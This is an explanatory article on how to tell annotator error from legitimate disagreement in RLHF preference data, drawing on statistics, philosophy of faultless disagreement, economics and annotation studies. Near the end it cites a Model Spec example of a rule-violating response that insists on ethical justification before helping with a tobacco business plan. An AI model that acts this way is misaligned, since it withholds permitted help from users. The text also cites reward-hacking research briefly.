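# Telling annotator error apart from legitimate disagreement

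## Preference labels and the disagreements in them

A preference label records which of two responses a person judged better. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect very large numbers of these labels and train their models to give the kind of answer people pick. Most of the people who supply the labels, called annotators, are paid contractors, though chatbot companies sometimes show ordinary users two answers and ask which is better.

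Annotators who judge the same two responses often disagree. Some disagreements come from mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, misreading the question or overlooking a false statement. A label given for an invalid reason like these is an annotation error. Other disagreements arise because annotators who read everything carefully want different things from an answer. A disagreement is legitimate when none of the differing labels is an error. A bare label records only the choice, so the data don't show whether it was a mistake or a considered preference. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training method that uses these labels, Lambert (2025) lists whether annotator disagreement is noise or signal among the field's open questions.

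### How annotators produce a label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses to prompts. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes some newer methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels. With either approach, flaws in the labels can affect what the language model learns to do.

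An annotator judges an item, which consists of a prompt and two responses to it. The procedure predates chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Their annotators watched two video clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, called the two equally good, or declined to compare them. They took three to five seconds on average to answer. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and threw out the pairs that annotators could not compare.

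Text takes longer to judge and needs longer instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors. They ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four gave six comparisons and a ranking of nine gave 36. The contractors often had to guess what the user wanted, because many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI told them to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which the paper calls quite high.

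Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale that has no middle, so the annotator must favor one response. Before training, developers commonly reduce the answer to which response was preferred, so an annotator who found A marginally better and one who thought B useless produce the same label. Lambert also points out that annotators judge each response relative to the alternative on the screen, so they may prefer one even when both are wrong.

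*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often produced by language models acting as judges. But Lambert (September 2026 edition) reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### From several labels to one score

A project that has several annotators judge each item must decide how to handle differing answers. The simplest method is majority vote, which keeps the most common label and drops the others. The remaining label becomes the gold label, which is treated as correct in training and testing.

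The reward model learns from these labels through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, long before anyone applied it to language models. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives the two responses. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or about a 73% chance that an annotator picks A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because only the gap matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

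The training penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the annotator's choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 for a label of A and 1.31 for a label of B. Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty across the dataset. Labels for A widen the gap between the two scores, while labels for B narrow it.

Taking a majority vote before training makes a near-even split count the same as a unanimous one. If five annotators split 3 to 2 for B on an item and all five labels go into the training set, the penalty on that item is lowest when the formula gives B a 60% chance, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41 in B's favour. After a majority vote, only one label for B remains, and the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows. Other items and the limits of the model will still hold the gap down somewhat, but the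 two dissenting labels no longer do.

### Two readings of the same probability

The 73% in the worked case can be interpreted in two ways, and the arithmetic is the same for both. On the noise reading, A is better for everyone, and annotators sometimes choose B because they are inattentive or uncertain. A label for B is then a mistake. On the population reading, 73% of people prefer A and 27% prefer B, so a label reflects which kind of person happened to be judging.

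Both readings are older than the formula. Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) began with a single observer who compares the same pair many times and sometimes answers differently. Thurstone then extended the theory to a group in which each person judges each pair once, and called this extension an assumption. Thurstone thought the assumption was probably safe for lifted weights, but was less sure about handwriting or English composition, where it was safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" for or against particular features. Annotators who disagree about whether a good answer should be long are split in much the same way.

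Work on reward models has long treated disagreement between annotators as noise. Christiano and colleagues' formula for predicting an annotator's choice assumes a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the comparison. Under that assumption, the predicted chance of picking the better clip never rises above 95%.

Recent simulation studies go further and describe labels as correct or incorrect. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) generates artificial labels from a known set of scores and makes them noisier by shrinking every gap between scores. If the simulated annotator labelled a pair correctly 90% of the time, halving the gaps lowers that to 75%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that 33.6% of its 300,000 simulated labels differ from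 their "noiseless counterparts". Simulated labels can be called correct or incorrect because the researchers set the true scores themselves. Nobody has such scores for human annotators, so calling the less popular label incorrect assumes that the annotators who chose it made an error, which is the point in dispute.

Liu and colleagues take the population reading. They treat the probability as the preference of the whole population and each label as a random draw from it, and they hold that an item of this kind typically has no "true label". Their model also assumes that, with some probability, an annotator is not paying attention and in effect flips a coin. If 70% of attentive annotators prefer A and one label in five is a coin flip, then A gets 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 66% of the labels. On this account, any label that came from a coin flip is an error, even if it favors the more popular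 response, and an attentive label for B is not an error.

Differences in taste and careless mistakes are mixed together in real annotation work. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, found significant disagreement even between annotators who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. The comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the two responses were similar.

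How useful a majority vote is depends on why annotators disagree. If there is a right answer and each annotator independently finds it 73% of the time, a majority of five finds it about 87% of the time, and a larger panel does better still. If instead 73% of the population prefers one response, a larger panel only makes us more certain which response is more popular, and the vote discards the preference of the other 27%.

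The formula is also less justified if people differ, because it requires one set of scores to account for everyone's choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists differences between annotators among the ways real data violate that requirement, and adds that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal which types of annotator are present. Cycles also violate it, because no three scores can reproduce a pattern in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

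### Five annotators and a question about rice

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Response A is two sentences long and tells the user to cool the rice quickly and eat it within a day. This matches the advice in the *Home food fact checker* (2025) from Britain's Food Standards Agency, and is well within the three to four days that the US Department of Agriculture's *Leftovers and Food Safety* allows for leftovers in general.

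Response B fills half a screen. It has clear headings, gives the same one-day limit, and covers portioning and reheating. It also gives four hours as the longest cooked rice can stand on the counter before refrigeration. That figure is wrong in both countries. The Food Standards Agency advises chilling rice within an hour if possible, and the USDA tells people to throw away perishable food that has spent more than two hours at room temperature.

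Five annotators judge the pair, and three choose B. One of those three noticed that the four-hour figure was wrong, but thought it a minor flaw in an answer about fridges and valued the detail. Another missed the error. The third meant to choose A and clicked the wrong button. Of the two who chose A, one caught the error. The other likes short answers and would have chosen A even if every number in B had been right.

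The dataset records only that B won, or at best that B won 3 to 2. Correcting the misclick alone reverses the result. If the annotator who overlooked the four hours also changes sides on seeing the figure, A wins 4 to 1, and the gap that best fits the five labels moves from 0.41 in B's favour to 1.39 in A's. Training a reward model on the uncorrected vote pushes it slightly towards favouring long, well-organised answers that contain a food-safety mistake.

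A larger panel would help with only part of this. Misclicks fall on both sides, so most of their effect cancels out over many items. Errors from overlooked facts cancel less, because a false line is probably easier to miss in half a screen of text than in two sentences, and annotators who skim will lean towards B together. Lambert lists preferences for wordiness and certain formatting among the biases a model can learn from preference data, though developers find these two easier to detect and reduce than some others.

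The labels on this item need different handling. The misclick and the overlooked figure are errors, and the project should remove those labels or, better, ask the two annotators to look again. The preference for brevity is real and belongs in the data. The preference for detail is also real, but the label expressing it is harder to classify, because the annotator saw a safety mistake and let it pass. A project that puts accuracy first would call that label an error too, though a project that asked only for an overall impression would find that hard to justify.

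Treating all five labels as noise or all five as sincere preferences would lead to mistakes. Liu and colleagues survey the usual remedies for noisy preference data, including filtering out suspect items and training with loss functions that are less sensitive to bad labels. These remedies suit a misclick, but applied to the annotator who likes short answers, they would create a false consensus. If the developer instead kept every label as a sincere preference, they would conclude that three people in five prefer B, when one of the three wanted A.

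The prompt may also cause some of the split. The user didn't say whether a number was enough or whether advice on storing rice would be welcome, so each annotator had to guess. If the prompt asked for a quick answer, the annotator who values detail might well choose A without any change in taste. Deleting labels or collecting more of them would not resolve this ambiguity.

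## What makes a preference label mistaken

A label can only be mistaken by some standard, and people who clean preference data don't always say which standard they use. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, used the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to errors, such as those caused by lapses of attention. Plank pointed out that the usual definition of reliable data assumes labels follow a given standard, asked which standard that is, and called for more theory on what separates an error from a hard case. At least five standards are available, and they lead to different conclusions about the five annotators who judged the two answers about cooked rice.

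### Five standards

The least demanding standard is whether the annotator pressed the button they meant to press. By this standard only the misclick is a mistake. The annotator who overlooked the four-hour figure pressed B intentionally.

On the reflection standard, a label is mistaken if the annotator would take it back after careful thought, with the relevant information in front of them. The misclick is a mistake by this standard too. The label from the annotator who overlooked the figure is probably also a mistake, but another annotator saw the same figure and still chose B, so we can't be certain. VariErr, a dataset of judgements about pairs of sentences, applies a version of this standard by showing annotators their own labels and reasons again.

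On another test, a label is mistaken if it rests on a false belief about the responses. This test identifies the error of the annotator who believed all of B's advice was correct, but it misses the misclick, which doesn't rest on a belief. A label that favors the response with the false statement is not necessarily mistaken, because facts about rice don't determine how much one wrong figure should count against better coverage of everything else. That weight has to come from the annotator's priorities or a project rule.

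If the project has written instructions, a label is mistaken when it breaks them. For example, if the instructions say that annotators must never prefer a response that contains unsafe advice, all three labels for B are mistaken, including the one from the annotator who noticed the figure but preferred B anyway. Asking annotators to apply a written standard instead of their own view is called prescriptive annotation.

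The last standard is the preferences of the people the data is meant to represent, often the chatbot's future users. OpenAI's contractors applied something like this standard when they guessed what a customer wanted. By this standard, a label can be wrong even if the annotator was careful and well informed. Suppose six users in ten would pick B, because most would skim past the four hours. Then both labels for A are wrong, and the misclicked label for B is right by accident.

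| Annotator and label | Intention | Reflection | Facts | Instructions (never prefer unsafe advice) | Users (most would pick B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the wrong figure, valued detail: B | Stands | Stands | Stands | Mistaken | Stands |
| Overlooked the figure: B | Stands | Probably mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken | Stands |
| Meant A, clicked B | Mistaken | Mistaken | Stands | Mistaken | Stands, by accident |
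| Caught the figure: A | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands | Mistaken |
| Likes short answers: A | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands | Mistaken |

Each label passes some of the five standards and fails others. An instruction to "remove the errors" from this item could therefore mean deleting one, two or three labels, and which ones would depend on the standard applied.

The column for users has the odd consequence that every minority taste becomes an error. Liu and colleagues avoid this by treating labels as random draws, so that only the panel as a whole can misrepresent people. But a panel can match the population for bad reasons, such as a labeling error. If six users in ten prefer B, the 3 to 2 split matches them exactly, even though it includes a misclick. The developer also has to decide whether to represent what users choose when skimming or what they would choose if they knew about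 the figure. A developer who wants safe advice will prefer the informed choice, which again depends on reflection.

Reflection is the most useful of the five for telling mistakes from honest differences. It catches both the misclick and the overlooked figure, and it doesn't treat a taste for brevity or detail as a mistake. But it works only if two people who have both reflected can disagree without either being wrong, and if reflection leads each of them to an answer. Philosophers have argued about the first condition, and economists about the second.

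### Whether both annotators can be right

If someone corrects the four-hour figure in B, the annotator who likes detail and the one who likes brevity will still disagree about the pair, and nobody can point to a mistake by either. Philosophers call this a faultless disagreement. *Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2004) defines it as a case where one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. One of its examples is whether Matisse was better than Picasso. People can still make mistakes about matters of taste. Someone who has forgotten what an actress looked like may wrongly judge another one prettier, and looking at a photograph again could correct that.

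Kölbel sets out a short argument that faultless disagreement is impossible, in order to resist it. Suppose one annotator believes that B is the better answer and another denies it. If B is better, the second annotator believes something untrue, and if B is not better, the first does. Either way, one of them has made a mistake. Besides ordinary logic, the argument assumes only that "B is better" is true exactly when B is better, and that believing something untrue is a mistake.

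Realists think there is a fact about which answer is better, so they accept the conclusion that one annotator is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which one. Many add that an annotator can be wrong without being at fault. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends the view that in at least some of these cases one side believes something false, but both sides have followed the norms for forming beliefs. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that realism is compatible with the kind of faultless disagreement we find over taste, and *Faultless Moral Disagreement* defends a similar position about morality.

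Softened realism implies that when two careful annotators disagree, one has given a false label without making any mistake that training could correct. Kölbel finds this puzzling. If both annotators had all the evidence and reasoned flawlessly, it is hard to see how one of them reached a falsehood. If they lacked some of the evidence, they should not have formed a view. Kölbel also objects to unsoftened realism, because it can't explain why we look again when two people count different numbers of chairs in a room, but not when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty.

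Contextualists say that two annotators who prefer different answers need not contradict each other. "B is the better answer" means roughly "B is better by my standards", so both can be right. On this view, a label is a report about the annotator, and it is mistaken only if it misreports which answer is better by that annotator's standards.

Kölbel objects to simple contextualism with an example. On Monday you believe that Matisse is better than Picasso, and also that you prefer Matisse. On Tuesday you look at a lot of paintings, and by Wednesday you have changed your mind. You would now say that Monday's belief about the painters was false but Monday's belief about your preference was true, which you could not say if the two beliefs had the same content. An annotator who looks at a pair again and says "I was wrong to pick B" is in the same position. The simple contextualist has to answer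 that the label was correct when it was given and the annotator's taste has changed since.

*Faultless Disagreement* (Zakkou, 2019), a book-length defense of contextualism, starts with two friends, Hannah, who says licorice is tasty, and Sarah, who says it isn't. If each is talking about her own palate, both are right but they aren't disagreeing. If each is talking about both palates, they are disagreeing but one of them is wrong. Zakkou keeps the first reading and adds that each speaker also conveys that her own standard of taste is superior, and they disagree about that.

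When people argue about writing, they often seem to think the other side is mistaken. Someone who likes detailed answers often thinks that people who want two sentences are missing something. But a click conveys much less than a conversation. If the interface asks "Which do you prefer?", it is hard to resist the contextualist reading, on which the label reports only the annotator's own preference. If it asks "Which is better?", some annotators will think they are answering for other people too.

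Kölbel's own solution is to change the argument's second assumption. On this view, truth is relative to a perspective, and a mistake is believing something untrue from your own perspective. Two annotators can then contradict each other without either being mistaken. But on some questions, such as how many chairs are in the room or how long rice can safely sit on a counter, everyone's perspective has to agree. So an annotator who picks B because the four-hour figure seemed sound may be mistaken even from their own perspective, while one who knew the figure was wrong but cared more about the rest of the response may not be.

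Expressivists deny that "licorice is tasty" is true or false, and compare it to "Yummy!" On that view, a preference label expresses a liking, so an annotator can give it by accident or insincerely, but it can't be false. Kölbel replies that expressivists who want to allow for real disagreement must still accept that it is a mistake to judge an option better when it isn't, and that the argument against faultless disagreement then works without mentioning truth.

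There is still a case for presuming error. Kölbel discusses a point by the philosopher Huw Price that if people treated every disagreement as harmless, they would have little reason to argue, and arguing is how they pool what they know. If a project attributes the split over the rice to taste, it won't ask the annotators about it and won't learn about the four hours. Kölbel responds that the most sensible practice is to presume error on some topics and allow faultless disagreement on others.

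For most annotation projects, it matters little whether relativism or contextualism is right, because under either view a project would keep both labels when two careful annotators differ in taste. Realism makes more difference, because if it is true, a majority vote can be evidence of which answer is really better. But defending a majority vote about brevity on these grounds requires some reason, beyond the votes themselves, to think that the popular taste in answer length is correct.

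### Purifying preferences of mistakes

Economists usually treat people's choices as evidence of their preferences. As the economist Kirby Nielsen told Caltech, telling a shopper who picked apples that they like oranges more "sounds crazy". But choices also change with details that have no obvious bearing on what people want. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others first received the mug and then said at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show which valuation is wrong.

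Many behavioral economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. The most ambitious form of the reflection standard comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging people towards better choices. They describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

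For Hausman, to prefer one option to another is to judge it more valuable after considering everything one thinks is relevant. A preference can therefore be mistaken because, like any judgement, it can rest on a false belief or bad reasoning. Where analysts have reason to suspect this, they should try to correct the error before using the preference as a guide to what is good for the person. The equivalent in annotation is to show the official advice on rice to the annotator who overlooked the four hours, and then ask again.

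Infante and colleagues accept that some choices can safely be called mistakes. If energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices and a customer misreads the tariffs and pays more, that is a mistake, because the prices rank the options whatever the customer thinks. They deny that this reasoning extends to choices such as cake or fruit, where there is no such ranking.

Infante and colleagues use the example of Joe, an ordinary man who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the cafeteria counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also perfect information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still be unable to rank them, because nobody has shown that there is a correct formula for trading health against pleasure. If his reasoning doesn't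 settle the choice, he makes no reasoning error in taking whichever is in front. Removing all of Joe's errors would therefore not uncover a hidden preference for fruit. Infante and colleagues say that economists who assume otherwise picture a rational agent inside each person, behind a shell of faulty psychology.

*On the Econ within* (Hausman, 2016) sorts this critique into three objections and questions each: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying such preferences. Hausman also describes a version of Joe who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Surely this Joe prefers the fruit, and we can say so without assuming there is a rational agent inside him.

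Joe's regret doesn't settle whether choosing the cake was a mistake. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied with a Joe who values his health but also values small pleasures and a little spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror and thinks about his waistline, but when he was hungry in the cafeteria, he would have regretted not having brought enough money to buy it. In both places he is weighing things that matter to him. Asking him which moment best represents his true self raises the same problem, because his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

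An annotator's preference can depend on the context in which they judge. Given a short and a long answer about cooking rice, an annotator who imagines being hungry with a pot in hand will want the short one. If a project leader asks the same annotator to reconsider and justify the choice, they may start noticing coverage and structure, and switch to the long one. The extra thought alone doesn't make the second judgement more correct, especially if users will be reading the answer while they cook.

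The objection applies much less to the overlooked figure, because official guidance shows what the annotator missed, as the price list does for the energy customer. It applies fully to the choice between brevity and detail. Infante and colleagues suggest that economists who need tidy preferences should admit that they are regularizing their data, that is, making it fit the model, and stop claiming to have found people's true preferences. They compare this to a model of unemployment that gives every job seeker one home, though some have two and some have none. Developers can defend majority voting in the same way, as a convenience that does not make the other labels errors.

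### People who revise their own choices

Whether reflection settles anything depends partly on how people behave, which Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They counted a choice as a mistake if it broke a rule the person wanted to follow and the person would not stand by it after understanding both the rule and the choice.

The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw general rules for choosing between lotteries and decided whether to let each rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. One rule was that if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C. The participants did not know which lotteries the rules would apply to, and real money depended on their decisions. Then they made 33 lottery choices of a kind that had led people to break these rules in earlier studies. Finally, the researchers showed them each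 conflict between a rule they had adopted and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

On average, about 85% of participants adopted each rule, but adopting a rule did not help them follow it. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 468 conflicts between adopted rules and choices, participants resolved 47% by changing their choices to fit the rule and 13% by dropping the rule. They left 37% unresolved, and the remaining 3% were mixed cases.

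So people treated about half of these choices as mistakes. Sometimes they decided instead that the rule was wrong, and annotators may do the same. For example, an annotator who says that accuracy always comes first but picks a helpful answer with a trivial date error may, on reflection, keep the label and soften the principle.

The rule about A, B and C forbids preference cycles, which the Bradley-Terry formula cannot reproduce, so the results also bear on those cycles. Participants who had adopted the rule and then broken it changed their choices to fit it in 66% of 41 conflicts and dropped the rule in only 5%. If annotators behave similarly, many cycles within one person's labels are errors by that person's own standards. A panel's majority votes, however, can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. If one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A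 and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Reflection would not remove this cycle, because no annotator has broken the rule.

An online version of the experiment, with 500 participants, was less encouraging. It tested only the rule that was hardest to grasp, along with a deliberately bad rule that reversed it. The sensible rule says that if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportions, while the bad rule says you should switch. Three quarters of the participants adopted the sensible rule and one quarter adopted the bad one. When their choices conflicted with a rule, participants changed the choices to fit it in 31% of cases for each rule. In the laboratory, the figures for this pair had been 34% for the sensible rule and 24% for the bad one, which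 is not a reliable difference either. Across all the laboratory rules, however, they were 47% for the sensible rules and 20% for the bad ones. When people have trouble understanding what they are reviewing, a changed answer is weak evidence that the first one was wrong.

### Pressure, fatigue and indecision

Suppose a project leader sends the rice item back only to the two annotators who chose A and tells them that most of their colleagues chose B. The annotator who caught the wrong figure might give in and switch to B. Taken literally, the reflection standard would then count the best-informed label in the set as an error, because the annotator withdrew it. The standard also needs to consider why the annotator changed their mind. Learning something about the responses is a good reason, and a much stronger one than learning that other people disagree, at least where the disagreement is over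 taste.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also worried that people might change their choices out of embarrassment if an expert explained a rule to them. This is one reason they had participants choose the rules first, so that people would in effect be taking their own advice. They included bad rules as a check, because participants who were merely trying to please the researchers should have adopted the bad rules as readily as the sensible ones. In the laboratory, only about 11% adopted each bad rule.

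An annotation project could run a similar check by returning some labels with a sound objection and others with a bogus one, such as a claim that A's correct one-day limit is wrong. If annotators withdraw their labels about as often in both cases, they are mostly just complying. The project should also return items to annotators in the majority, to measure how often people change an answer merely because someone asks them to look again. Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't measure this, because they feared that letting people revise choices that already fitted the rules would tire them.

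Fatigue can distort the result in the other direction, because tired annotators may confirm labels they would otherwise withdraw just to finish. In the main experiment, participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at the last, a rise that could be chance. In another version, they had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves, so they adopted more rules and had more conflicts to review. In that version, the unresolved share rose from 33% to 65%.

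Some annotators reflect honestly and stay undecided. They would not withdraw the label they gave, because the other one would be no better, but they would not defend it either. Such a label is neither an error, since there was no correct answer to miss, nor a preference. It resembles what survey researchers call a non-attitude, an answer from someone who holds no opinion.

The practical remedy is to let annotators record a tie. Suppose that, of five annotators judging the corrected rice answers, two prefer A, one prefers B, and two can't decide. On a scale with no middle option, the undecided pair might both choose B because it is longer and looks more thorough, and B wins 3 to 2. If the interface accepts ties and the developer counts each as half a vote for each response, as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips, A wins 3 to 2. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases,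 but the gap that best fits the labels moves from 0.41 in B's favor to 0.41 in A's.

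## Matters of fact, matters of taste and the instructions given

Annotators usually have to weigh several questions to choose a preferred response, and they can look up the answers to only some of them. If every item were purely factual or purely a matter of taste, a project could clean its preference data fairly easily by treating dissent on the factual items as error and dissent on the rest as legitimate.

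### One click, several questions

In the rice pair, an annotator can check whether one day in the fridge and four hours on the counter are safe limits. If the user had asked for three bullet points, anyone could count them. But nobody can look up how much detail is welcome or whether a warm tone is better than a brisk one. On more sensitive prompts, annotators may also have to judge whether the model should have refused to answer.

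Two annotators can agree on the score for every criterion and still choose different responses. Suppose both give response A 10 out of 10 for accuracy and 3 for coverage, and both give B 6 for accuracy and 9 for coverage. One annotator weights accuracy at 70% and coverage at 30%, so A gets 7.9 and B gets 6.9. The other weights accuracy at 40% and coverage at 60%, so A gets 5.8 and B gets 7.8. With these scores, anyone who weights accuracy above 60% will pick A.

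Real annotators probably don't add up points like this, and some will reject any answer that contains a safety mistake. But an oversight can produce the same label as a difference in weights. If the first annotator had missed the wrong figure and given B 10 for accuracy, B would have won by 9.7 to 7.9, and the label would have matched the second annotator's.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how people weigh the parts. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of a series of value-laden prompts. They then rated criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. For one prompt, about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the features participants wanted include both leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it and explaining the Islamic context.

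The researchers used one set of weights to combine the crowd's average ratings into a score for each response, then tested the score on new responses. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The score matched the crowd's averaged ranking on about 75% of pairs, so it predicted the crowd's preferences better than individual ones. Some of that gap may come from careless mistakes, which averaging also cancels out.

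*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) sorts annotation tasks by how much they depend on the annotator. Counting the words in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is noise. A project can write rules for describing what an image shows, though reasonable people will sometimes differ. Identifying sexist language draws on personal experience and belief, so disagreement is information worth keeping. The scale is useful for whole tasks, but comparing two chatbot answers can involve all three kinds of judgement.

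People also disagree about which questions are subjective. Kraus and Kroll had 80 participants say whether each of 50 questions called for a subjective or value-based response. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.21, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The questions were probably harder than most, because two automatic classifiers had disagreed on them, but those are also the questions a project would most need to sort.

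### Asking for a view or asking for a rule

What counts as an error also depends on what the project asked the annotators to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Descriptive annotation encourages annotators to give their own view, as a survey does, and suits researchers who want to know what people believe. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply a written standard. It suits, for example, a social media company that needs a model to enforce its content policy. They don't rank the two, but they urge projects to choose one, because data collected without a choice neither records people's beliefs nor reflects one belief applied consistently.

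To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two groups answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", but only one received detailed guidelines.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
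|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Apply the criteria, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. In the descriptive group, annotators would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, because one of the two labels was much more common than the other. They actually agreed 74% of the time, which is about a fifth of the way from 67% to 100%, so the group's kappa was 0.20.

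Annotators in the control group were given a definition and a question about criteria, but they agreed no more than people who were giving their personal opinions. Disagreement in both groups also tended to fall on the same posts. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with little instruction fall back on their own views. A project that asks "Which response is better?" and adds a sentence about helpfulness is probably collecting opinions, even if that wasn't the aim.

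The experiment used only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so disagreement in the descriptive group was higher than it would have been on ordinary posts. The prescriptive group's prompt included an instruction to disregard personal feelings, which the prompt printed for the control group lacks. Some of the gap between those two groups may come from that instruction rather than the guidelines.

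### When a dissenting label is an error

Under a written standard, such as the rule against preferring unsafe advice, a dissenting label can be an error even if it reflects the annotator's sincere view. But Röttger and colleagues treat every disagreement in prescriptive annotation as a reason to investigate, because either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear or incomplete.

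When a project asks annotators for their personal views, a dissenting label usually isn't an error, though annotators can still misclick or overlook a figure. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement alone isn't enough to tell such mistakes from real differences of view, so low agreement in a descriptive project is not evidence of poor data.

Much preference collection mixes the two approaches. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT contractors instructions, but two contractors could follow them and still guess differently at what a customer wanted. Hate speech data have the same problem. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets and judged that two fitted neither approach clearly. One of those two gave annotators 11 detailed criteria, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, and each annotator had to decide which hashtags were problematic.

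When a project's instructions mix fact and taste, the same label can be a mistake under one part of them and a fair answer under another. If the rice project said "prefer accurate answers" and then asked "Which do you like better?", an annotator who noticed the wrong figure and still chose B has broken the first instruction but answered the question as asked.

### Behavior specifications as a written standard

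AI developers now publish documents that could serve as a written standard for preference labels, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a few hard rules that no user can override and a larger set of defaults. Users can change defaults about tone and style just by how they write, but they have to ask explicitly for a departure from truthfulness. For some prompts, the Spec also gives a compliant response and one that violates a rule, much like preference items with an answer key. In one example, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the violating response insists on ethical justification first.

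For the rice item, such a document settles part of the dispute by placing the four-hour figure under truthfulness and the length of the answer under style. But the ranking of defaults determines which instructions can override them, not how much an annotator should count one wrong figure against a more complete answer.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, and the guidance now follows five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the update also dropped most of the style rules. An annotator using the new version would therefore have less guidance on length and tone and would have to rely more on taste.

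Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the five values often conflict and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. If that is right, annotators could agree on all the examples and still disagree on the pairs where a standard would be most useful.

OpenAI has published little about how human annotators apply the Spec when they compare responses. In its closest study, *Collective alignment* (2025), which drew on the same participants as CoVal, people ranked responses by their own preferences without reviewing the Spec, and a model ranked the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. They are not annotator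 errors, because nobody had asked the participants to apply the Spec. OpenAI also cautions that the Spec is "inherently underspecified", so no ranking based on it can be fully objective.

### How well people and models apply a text

Studies of labelling against other written standards suggest that agreement depends heavily on how easily an answer can be checked. In *CompOrca* (2026), two annotators used a fixed codebook to judge whether responses had complied with a request. They agreed on 96.7% of 150 examples, with a kappa of 0.933.

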